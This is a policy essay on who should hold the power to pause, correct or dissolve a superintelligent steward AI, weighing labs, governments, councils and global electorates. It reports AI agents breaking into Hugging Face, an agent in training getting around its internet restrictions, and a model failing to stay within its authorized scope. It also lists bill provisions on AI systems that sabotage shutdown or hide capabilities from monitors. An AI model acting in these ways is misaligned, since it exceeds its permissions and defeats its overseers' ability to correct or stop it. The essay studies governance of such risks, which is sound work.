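# Who should hold authority to correct or dissolve a superintelligent steward

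## The powers to be assigned and the tests for assigning them

A superintelligent steward is a hypothetical AI system that people entrust with governing or safeguarding civilization on humanity's behalf. Override authority is the recognised right to pause such a system, correct it, or permanently end its mandate. Even if engineers solve the problem of making the system stoppable, the political question of which humans should have the right to stop it remains open.

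Legal scholars have mostly neglected the political problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should constitute the power to halt an AI, finds that earlier work treats the stop as one of many functions a human overseer performs, or as one of several enforcement measures. Kolt, one of the scholars it discusses, quotes Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents may end up like space junk unless some framework specifies "under what authority to turn them off", but does not pursue the question.

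### The steward and the singleton

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) defines superintelligence as general artificial intelligence that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. Part of that advantage is speed, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) states that such systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At three hundred times human speed, a steward would have the equivalent of three hundred days in the one day a committee needs to convene.

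The usual term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level is "singleton" (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). Under Bostrom's definition, that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify.

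Under this definition, if a council can dissolve the steward, the steward is not the highest authority, because it cannot prevent every threat to its own existence. The highest authority is either the council or the council and the steward together. A holder of override authority (a person, office or body that has all or part of it) would therefore have the highest position in the world, even if the holder never used that authority.

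MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, reach a similar conclusion by considering a practical case. They suppose that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people in all areas, might grow into a de facto world government if progress is fast enough. The obvious way to run the project is to give its governing board ultimate authority, including over cases that the system's constitution leaves unclear and over changes to the constitution itself. The board would then control the project's systems and the later systems they build. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that this scenario is speculative, since it requires fast, concentrated progress that may never come. But this report assumes their scenario, because it concerns a world that has already handed its affairs to a steward.

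Bostrom argues that a good singleton, the role a steward would fill, could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races or a race to burn through the resources of space. His argument against a singleton is that everything would depend on one power. When a single state goes bad today, other states overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life can be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this. Override authority is meant to replace these checks, but it is a rather weak replacement because it relies on a few people to act, while rivalry and emigration needed nobody's permission.

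Over a long enough term of office, even a small doubt about whether a steward's alignment has been verified makes it worth keeping a way to remove the steward. An aligned steward, one that wants what humanity would want it to want, might not need such a check, but it would be hard to know that we had one. A reader commenting in the newsletter of the research group Forethought grants that people might live freer lives under a benevolent machine ruler than they do today, but objects that it is difficult to solve alignment and to verify that the solution will hold robustly forever. A newsletter comment is a weak source, but the argument depends little on the commenter's authority.

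### The Last Judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests an early version of such an exit. It proposes that a superintelligence work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and that it act where those wishes agree. Because the calculation might go wrong, the programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to peek at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 or 0.

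The Last Judge has limited authority. The Judge decides before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, after which the programmers have no special role. The Judge cannot pause the system or amend its goals. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. He does not commit to the idea, writing that the theory might turn out to require a Last Judge and that setting one up safely would not be trivial.

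He bans steering because programmers who tinker with a running system until it produces what they like have taken over the world. He also saw that a bare veto turns into steering if someone uses it often enough. If the first design fails inspection, he would allow the programmers perhaps three tries in all, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Going through sixteen designs to find a good one would amount to four bits, and he thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to do that. Likewise, someone who may dissolve one steward after another until they get one they like has a crude power of correction, even if the charter doesn't grant it.

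Yudkowsky's deeper worry was whether the past should have a veto over the future. He supposes that if Americans from 1800 saw America in 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 with an off switch might well have used it on a society better than their own. So overseers' horror at a steward's world is weak evidence that the steward has failed, and it becomes weaker the longer the steward has been at work.

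### Pause, correction and dissolution

Overseeing a steward in office takes more than a single yes-or-no decision before launch. Legislators have started to distinguish between powers over ordinary AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill still in committee in Congress in September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Throttling and suspending are both kinds of pause. None of the three powers covers changing the system's purpose, which is the power most worth arguing about for a steward.

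A pause is a temporary and reversible halt to some or all of the steward's actions. It is the most urgent power and requires the least knowledge, since its holder needs good grounds for suspicion but not a diagnosis. The steward can resume its work after a pause, but the harm to other people may be permanent. If the steward balances the electricity supply, for example, an hour's halt may kill people. Kolt notes in *The Law of Stop* that shutdown may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings. The same concern applies to pauses, and it is a reason to prefer halting one activity while leaving the rest running.

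A correction changes the steward's goals, rules or powers and leaves it in office. Holders can reverse a correction with another one, provided the first did not change who may correct, but they cannot reverse what the steward did in between. Correction needs by far the most knowledge, since the holders must understand both what is wrong and which change would fix it, in a system cleverer than they are. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who can only treat the technology as a black box, about which accredited experts make cryptic and sometimes conflicting pronouncements, is probably at a disadvantage. Correction is also the power most worth stealing, because it gives a thief control of the steward, while control of the pause only lets them cause disruption and perhaps extort a ransom.

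Dissolution is the permanent end of the steward's mandate and operation. Deciding on it requires a different kind of knowledge, less about how the steward works than about who would run what it ran and whether anyone still remembers how.

Correction and dissolution are seldom urgent if a pause is available, which is the main reason for treating the three powers separately. Bostrom and colleagues want the transition to superintelligence to take place where somebody can either decide rapidly or slow events down enough for slower procedures to work. A pause does the latter, giving a large, deliberate body weeks to consider the graver acts of correction and dissolution. The pause needs a time limit, because a holder who could renew it indefinitely could in effect dissolve the steward without a vote.

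### Starting an act and blocking one

A key is one holder's share of override authority, whether a legal vote, a physical device or a cryptographic secret. It may give the holder a right to start, which is the power to bring about a pause, a correction or a dissolution, or a right to block, which is the power to prevent one that others want. A state with a veto on an international council has a right to block, so it can keep the steward running against the wishes of every other member but cannot stop the steward by itself.

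Yudkowsky thought that "no" should be easier than "yes". In his scheme, ruling something out takes less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes than steering humanity towards something specific, although later in the same essay he made this an optional feature. The principle is clear enough for the Last Judge, because refusing to launch leaves humanity where it was. It is harder to apply once the steward is in office, because "no" could mean a vote against dissolving the steward or a vote against letting it carry on.

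How hard it is to stop the steward depends on both the number of keys required and what happens when nobody acts. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could depend on a keep-alive signal, so that the system would run only if a message arrived from the authorities every minute. If five keyholders must all sign that message, any one of them can stop the steward by not signing.

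### Wrongful use and failure to act

Override authority can go wrong through wrongful use, such as halting a steward that was doing its job or "correcting" it to serve a faction, or through failure to act when someone should have used it.

If five holders can dissolve a steward that otherwise keeps running, they risk the same two errors as nuclear commanders: acting when they shouldn't and failing to act when they should. Under a one-key rule, any holder may dissolve the steward alone. A bad steward is then unlikely to stay in office, because all five holders would have to miss the problem or lose their nerve, but one excitable, corrupt or badly informed holder can dissolve a good steward. Under an all-keys rule, a good steward is dissolved only if all five misjudge it, but a single absent, frightened or bribed holder is enough to keep a bad one in office.

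MacAskill and Hadshar offer a very simplified model in which each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, so the chance that four leaders would all want this is much less than 1 percent. The model assumes that each leader's choice is independent of the others'. It also leaves out the risk that a justified stop will be blocked. If stopping the system requires the same four signatures, each added leader is one more person who can withhold consent.

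Changing the number of keys therefore makes one error less likely and the other more likely, as long as the holders and their information stay the same. Better information can reduce both. If all the holders rely on one adviser, that can undo the benefit of having several holders, because they would all repeat the adviser's mistakes.

There is some reason to expect that people will fail to act against a steward more often than they will wrongly dissolve it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that even when a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives don't favor using it, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. Nitzberg worried that people would have to decide before they had all the information. Both men were talking about present-day AI. Halting a system that a whole civilization relies on would be more disruptive,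 so people would presumably be more reluctant to do it. Wrongful dissolution may still be the worse error.

### Four tests

Any proposed holder can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, so it helps to ask a concrete question about each criterion.

The test of legitimacy is whether people who opposed a particular decision to dissolve the steward would still accept that the holder was entitled to make it. Bostrom and colleagues name legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability among the principles that a machine intelligence revolution could undermine. At least one laboratory, OpenAI, has conceded the general point in principle. Its *Governance of superintelligence* states that the governance of the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight.

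The speed test measures how long it takes to get from the first alarm to a valid pause at three in the morning, with one holder out of reach. If the pause passes this test, a much less strict version is enough for correction and dissolution.

The test for resistance to capture is how many people an outsider would have to bribe, threaten or persuade to control the decision. Capture means control of a holder's decision by a party whose interests differ from those the holder is meant to serve. Persuasion is on the list because a faction might not need bribes if it had what Bostrom and colleagues call a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost any person or group into almost any position. They suggest that consent might count as valid only if the human party had a qualified AI adviser.

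To test whether an assignment of powers is fair to nations left without a key, we can ask what such a nation can do when a decision goes against it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears her share of the risk from it. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits. Their argument supports compensating her, but they do not go on to argue that she should also have a say in the decisions.

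### The obedience assumption and the candidates

All of this assumes that the steward obeys a valid order, meaning an order from as many of the right holders of authority as the current rule requires. Without that obedience, it makes no difference who holds the authority. The choice of holders matters more when the steward is perfectly obedient, because it will also carry out valid orders that they should never have given.

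The main candidates are these:

- The laboratory that built the system could keep the authority, through its board or its chief executive.
- One government, probably the one with jurisdiction over the laboratory, could take it.
- A founding club of states could hold it jointly and decide later whom else to admit.
- A council of states could hold it, with some or all of its members able to veto an act.
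- All the world's states could hold it together and act by supermajority.
- A global assembly of citizens could hold it, with members whom voters elect or a lottery selects.
- Many unlike parties, such as governments, courts and scientific bodies, could hold one key each, under a rule that no party can act alone.

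## Who is entitled to a say

One way to choose among these candidates would be to hold a vote, but somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Putting that question to a vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, quotes Frederick Whelan, who named the problem, as concluding that democracy cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group itself".

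Suppose a laboratory and four governments agree, by a perfectly fair vote, that each will hold one key to the steward. The fairness of the vote doesn't establish that these five were the right parties to make the decision.

David Miller, in a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), describes two ways to respond to the problem without solving it. The conservative response keeps existing electorates, on the grounds that redrawing them only replaces one arbitrary line with another, while the radical response lets people outside any boundary challenge it. The conservative response is weaker here than in ordinary politics, because no electorate for removing a steward exists yet. The closest substitute is the present set of states, whose borders were drawn for other reasons.

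The alternative is to find a principle for deciding who has standing, or a right to a say, before anybody votes. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini identifies three main proposals. One gives a say to people who share a nationality or culture, which is little help with a power that many different peoples live under. Of the two leading proposals, one gives a say to the people a decision affects and the other to the people it binds.

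### People whom a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that who is "actually affected" depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. We therefore can't choose the voters by first identifying who is actually affected.

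If the holders vote on whether to make the steward move a shipping lane from one port to another, the dockers at the old port lose their jobs only if the motion passes, but they should have a vote either way. Goodin therefore gives a vote to everyone "possibly affected", not just those "actually affected". He includes people who would be affected by options that might have been on the agenda, since otherwise whoever sets the agenda could exclude people by leaving options off it. Under this standard, nearly everyone in the world would have a vote on nearly every decision.

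Many readers take this as a reason to drop the principle. Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but worried that he had opened Pandora's box. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in United States elections. Others look for a narrower version, and *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby 2020) lists "probably affected" as a middle option. That version would shorten the list considerably for a town council but do little for a steward responsible for all of civilization, because almost everybody is probably affected by a decision to end its mandate.

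Miller's objection is more serious. He doubts that having an interest in a decision gives anyone a right to take part in it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Employees of a firm that bids for a government contract have no claim to help award it. On his view, these people can demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration.

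I think the analogy is weaker for a steward than for a selection committee. A rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, and usually has a vote on the employment law the committee must follow. Someone who lives under a global steward has no other steward to turn to. But Miller's examples show that people with an interest in a decision may be entitled to something less than a vote.

### People whom a decision binds

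The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to a body's binding decisions. Miller thinks it better explains why anyone should have a vote at all, because people who must live under rules risk domination by whoever makes them, and a vote gives them some protection. He also reports Ludvig Beckman's distinction between being subject in the sense of having a legal duty to obey and in the sense of living within reach of institutions that can force one to obey. People could be subject to a steward in either sense without the other, for example if it issued rules for a region where it could not enforce them.

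Abizadeh bases his version on coercion. He takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the view that an autonomous life needs adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options and independence from the will of others. Coercion always invades independence, even when it leaves plenty of options. A state therefore owes a justification to the people it coerces, and on a democratic view this requires giving them a real chance to take part in the political process. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them, including those who never meant to cross. A law against murder likewise coerces people who have no wish to kill.

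Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replied that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from coercing them, and need not damage their autonomy. In his example, Jane tells Peter that she won't come along if he picks a particular Thai restaurant, which rules out one evening but leaves him free to enjoy many others. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answered that if Jane threatens to kill Peter for going to that restaurant, she is surely coercing him, however many other restaurants he could still choose.

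Abizadeh has the stronger argument, since force is what we fear from states and would fear from a steward. But his principle would entitle a great many people to a say. Goodin makes the same complaint about the all-subjected principle in general, noting that states now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking anywhere in the world. Miller answers that only subjection that actually shapes a person's life should count, and that few non-Americans had even noticed that American law applied to them.

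### A steward over everyone and a steward over some

These disputes hardly matter if the steward rules everyone. Such a steward might run the world's defence against epidemics and have the power to quarantine any district. Suppose the holders are considering a correction that would require it to get local doctors' consent first. The correction would affect a farmer in the Bolivian highlands by changing her chances of catching a disease and of being confined to her house. She is also subject to the steward in both of Beckman's senses. Even Miller's stricter test seems to include her, since a quarantine order makes her stay at home rather than merely closing off one option among many.

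The same is true of every other living person, so both principles give all of humanity a say. This also makes the boundary problem much less serious, because it leaves no living person outside the group to question who defined it.

Small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities have interests but may be unable to judge them, so others would have to speak for them, as they would for people not yet born. The steward is a more unusual case, because dissolution would affect it if it has interests. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also writing in Bowman's collection, find that neither principle excludes an AI from membership simply for being an AI. They would require it to meet standards of both agency and moral patienthood, roughly the capacities to act for reasons and to be wronged, and they are unsure that any AI ever will.

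The principles lead to different answers if the steward rules only some territories. Suppose three upstream countries have put a steward in charge of their dams, and a downstream country has refused to join. In a drought the steward holds back water, and the downstream harvest fails. The upstream holders must decide whether to correct the steward so that it always releases a minimum flow.

The downstream farmers have a strong claim to a say under the all-affected principle, but they appear to have none under the all-subjected principle, because the steward has given them no orders. That could change if the steward had authority to use force against anyone who tampered with the dams. On Abizadeh's account, this threat would make the farmers subject to the steward, while Miller would probably call it prevention. It seems rather perverse for a farmer's standing to depend on a threat of force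 when her complaint is about the water.

This case supports the suggestion by Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, to treat the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle. They find serious difficulties in even the best account of being subject to law. On their suggestion, being bound by a steward is one especially serious way of being affected by it, and people it affects in other ways may still have standing.

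The farmers can have a say without getting a vote on every decision. Miller separates three things a designer can change: who decides, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which subjects the body may decide. The upstream countries could give the downstream country a say on river questions only. They could extend the steward's rule to the lower valley, though its people have already refused that. Or they could transfer authority over the river from the steward to a joint commission. If the dams can be run separately from everything else, the commission looks best, because it leaves each country's other affairs alone.

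### Say in proportion to stake

Both principles determine who has a say but not how much. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not just money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase a person's stake. On this view, equal votes are right for general elections within a country, where stakes are roughly equal, but wrong where stakes obviously differ. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also observe that every election so far has given people unequal weights, usually one for each member of the electorate and zero for everyone else.

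They support the idea with a theorem. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, which measures how much that person stands to gain or lose. If everybody votes for the option that serves them better, the side with more to gain in total wins, so the vote always selects the option with the higher sum of *f*(*I*).

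Suppose 10,000 people live in a small island state, and the steward's plan for the world's coasts would leave it under water. The holders could correct the plan, but that would make each of the eight billion people elsewhere slightly worse off. If everyone has an equal vote, the islanders are outnumbered 800,000 to one and can only hope that other people will be generous.

With proportional votes, and assuming every outsider votes against them, the islanders win if each of them would lose more than 800,000 times what each outsider would save. Money is a crude substitute for flourishing, but it shows the scale. If the steward's plan saves each outsider one cent, the islanders win if losing their country would harm each of them by more than $8,000. If it saves each outsider ten dollars, the threshold is $8 million. The extra weight that *f* gives to the badly off would lower both thresholds.

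Proportionality gives the islanders a chance that equal votes deny them, but it does not guarantee their survival, because very small savings, spread over enough people, can still outweigh the loss of the island. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend individual rights by arguing that only one person has a stake in some matters, such as what she thinks or whether someone may beat her. This defence does not cover the islanders, since everybody else has a stake in the cost of the coasts. A designer who thinks that nobody should be able to trade away a people's existence would have to give the islanders a right to block as well as proportional votes.

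Measuring stakes is the other difficulty, because the theorem requires a separate weight for every pair of options. An islander might care a great deal whether the holders correct the steward or leave it alone, but hardly at all whether they correct it or dissolve it. Angell and Huseby likewise hold that a person's weight should depend only on how much the decision at hand affects her. The islanders' votes would then carry extra weight on sea levels and ordinary weight on satellite traffic.

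A permanent share of the keys cannot do this, because it stays the same for every question. It is also unclear who should set the weights. The steward would probably make the best estimates, but it should not decide how much each vote counts when the decision is about its own removal. The founders could instead agree on a few broad classes of decision, with higher weights for people whose homes or lives are at risk. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a general guideline, not an exact formula, so a rough scheme like this would be consistent with it.

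### Standing without a key

Everyone alive may have standing in a decision to dissolve a global steward, but eight billion people cannot each hold a key to the pause, because nobody could reach enough of them quickly in an emergency. People can have standing without holding a key. They could vote for the holders, have a representative who holds a key for them, or vote directly on a correction when there is time. A right to petition would oblige the holders to consider a question and answer it by a fixed date. The least demanding form of standing is a right to reasons, under which the holders must explain to the people concerned why they acted or declined to act.

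Theorists who disagree about who is entitled to a say mostly accept that this question is separate from how much say people should get and in what form. Miller thinks people with an interest in a decision are usually owed due consideration, sometimes consultation, and only in a narrow range of cases a seat on the deciding body. Abizadeh insists on participation but leaves open whether it may be through representatives. He would also give foreigners more or less say over a border depending on how much entry matters to them.

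The objection is that this is very convenient for the powerful. Five keyholders who owe everyone else only a hearing could hold hearings indefinitely without giving up any power. In Bowman's collection, Goodin recalls that just before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* trusted the middle classes, who were about to gain the vote, to help the poor gain it too. Once the middle classes had the vote, they began defending institutions they had attacked. A right to reasons is especially weak protection because, as Abizadeh notes, an enlightened autocrat could issue laws that are justifiable to everyone.

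Abizadeh would allow a single state to control its own border only if institutions that give all of humanity a voice had delegated that control to it, for reasons addressed to everyone. Applied to a steward, this means that people without the power to correct or dissolve it must have helped choose those who hold that power, and must be able to replace them. A council that picks its own successors would not meet that condition, however many petitions it answered.

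I find this reply convincing for large groups, who could use a power to replace the holders, but much less convincing for the islanders. Miller warns that admitting a minority to a vote may change nothing if the majority carries on as before, and 10,000 people will always be too few to remove anyone. They need a remedy that works even when they are outvoted.

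## A single holder: the building laboratory or one government

Giving one holder all the override authority avoids the problems of dividing votes, and it is roughly how the world treats its most powerful AI systems today. The company that built a system can switch it off, and the government with jurisdiction can try to make the company do so. Companies and governments both had to make such decisions several times in 2026. Those decisions concerned commercial products much weaker than a steward, so they show who claims authority and how those claimants behave under pressure, but not how a steward would fare.

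### The laboratory's knowledge and its board

The case for the laboratory is that it knows the system best. Its engineers trained the steward and keep its records, so they could probably tell a fault from an odd but harmless decision sooner than a minister could. They also need no treaty or quorum to act, so an engineer on night duty could pause the steward within minutes of an alarm, which would easily pass the speed test.

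But the laboratory may not be the first to notice a problem. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The builder's advantage would also shrink over time, because after thirty years in office a steward might have little in common with the system its engineers once understood.

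It also matters who within the laboratory has the authority. OpenAI had tried to settle this by putting the company under a nonprofit board, which owed its main duty to humanity and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors left the board.

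The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in removing Altman, although his conduct had not required it (OpenAI, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, 2024). The old board's authority failed in practice because the company was worth little without its staff, and the staff were ready to leave.

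A board could have more authority over a steward than the board had over its company in 2023. A steward that obeys valid orders would carry out the board's instructions whatever the staff thought of them, and a walkout would matter much less if the steward could do the engineers' work. Four directors could then rewrite the goals of the system that runs civilization. The employees in 2023 had their own interests, including valuable shares, but they still limited the board's power, and a steward would remove that limit.

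A laboratory with a board like OpenAI's scores four on the test of resistance to capture, because an outsider would have to win over four directors. If the directors have learned from 2023 to defer to their chief executive, the score falls to one, because the outsider would have to win over only the chief executive.

### Pledges and pauses

A laboratory might bind itself in advance to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

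A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may simply take its place. That argument would not apply to a steward without rivals. The case also shows that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself, and is most likely to do so when keeping it hurts its business.

Both companies have nevertheless stopped work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, after the Hugging Face attack, in part of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

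In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that run and announced a training pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

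These pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop its own work. But the companies mostly halted training, testing and a future release, which customers did not yet depend on. It is harder to switch off a product that people already rely on and pay for, and a steward would be that kind of product. The companies also decided for themselves how long each pause would last and when it was safe to resume.

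The heads of the laboratories do not seem eager to make these decisions alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could reduce one weakness of company control by noticing problems that the company had missed or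 preferred not to see. But the auditor has no authority to correct or dissolve the steward, so the company could ignore its findings.

A laboratory does worst on legitimacy and fairness. Nobody outside it chose its directors, and a country harmed by their decision can do little more than complain or sue. Someone who opposed dissolving a steward would have little reason to accept a company board's right to order it, even if the company had the best engineers in the world.

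### Selling the company to everyone

One way to make company control fairer is to widen ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom considers leaving artificial general intelligence to companies that operate under the host government's rules and whose shares people anywhere in the world can buy. He compares this with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium of states that ran early communications satellites.

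He defends the model by comparing it with a new world body and a national project. Company law and property rights already exist, and courts know how to apply them, while a new world body would have to write its rules in a hurry. A national project could exclude foreigners entirely. If a foreign pension fund owns part of the leading company, its members gain when the company succeeds, and their government has less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the company's.

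The model shares profits much better than it shares override authority. Shareholders would elect the directors who hold the keys, with votes in proportion to their shares. The *World Inequality Report 2022*, by Lucas Chancel, Thomas Piketty and colleagues, estimated that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, those four billion people would have about 2 percent of the votes. The Bolivian farmer who may have to stay at home under the steward's quarantine orders would probably have no vote.

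Founders could give everyone a free share, but people who needed cash would soon sell theirs to people who didn't. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the shares would then work much like citizenship, and it would be simpler to give people votes directly.

Shareholders' incentives are a further problem. They would profit if the steward charged high fees, and their investment might become worthless if the board dissolved the steward. An electorate of investors would therefore tend to fail to act, however many countries they came from. Some shareholders could also live under the steward, but the largest would have by far the most money to lose.

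Wide ownership also leaves foreign shareholders exposed to the host government, which can regulate or seize the company. For the same reason, a laboratory can be the sole holder of override authority only as long as its government allows.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included foreign nationals employed by the company. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

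Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

The order shows that one government can act quickly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Officials then overruled the company with a letter. If the danger was real, the government did the main thing we would want it to do, which is to stop a dangerous product that its maker wanted to keep selling.

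It is unclear whether the danger was real. An article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The US government then had the model disabled within 24 hours of a complaint from another company, while already in litigation with Anthropic over a separate dispute. This does not prove that the complaint was unfounded or that officials acted out of spite. But a designer worried about capture should notice that one complaint was enough. A rival or political enemy of the company would have had a motive to make the same complaint, and nobody outside the government could check the reasons for the order.

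Lawyers also disagreed about whether the order was legal. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in the legal outlet Lawfare, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more skeptical and questioned whether export rules cover someone who only uses a model on the company's servers. The rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but they do not count theoretical access as a release. They also exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

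According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's broader complaint is that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now had a kill switch to use on American laboratories whenever a vulnerability surfaced, whoever reported it.

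Users abroad had no part in this. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), written for an Indian audience, describes how businesses around the world lost overnight a model they had built their work on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, allows that the order may have answered a legitimate security concern or been a disproportionate response, but he does not think it was a deliberate kill switch against European allies.

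He may well be right about the motive, but it makes little difference to a firm in Lyon or Bangalore that has lost the model. It also doesn't change the terms of the order, which applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. If it had been able to check every user's nationality, only people with no vote in US elections would have lost access.

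That accident gave foreign users some protection, because American customers had the same reason to want the models back. A steward could presumably distinguish people by nationality easily, so if it obeyed one government, it could withdraw a service from foreigners on that government's order without inconveniencing voters at home.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the US government a more orderly version of this power. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Officials have few other tools. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley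 and colleagues, 2026), found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and swiftly stop a runaway AI by cutting its electricity.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the secretary of homeland security give the orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

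The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses are exempt, so the bill might not cover a steward that a public body ran free of charge.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

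- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without authorization.

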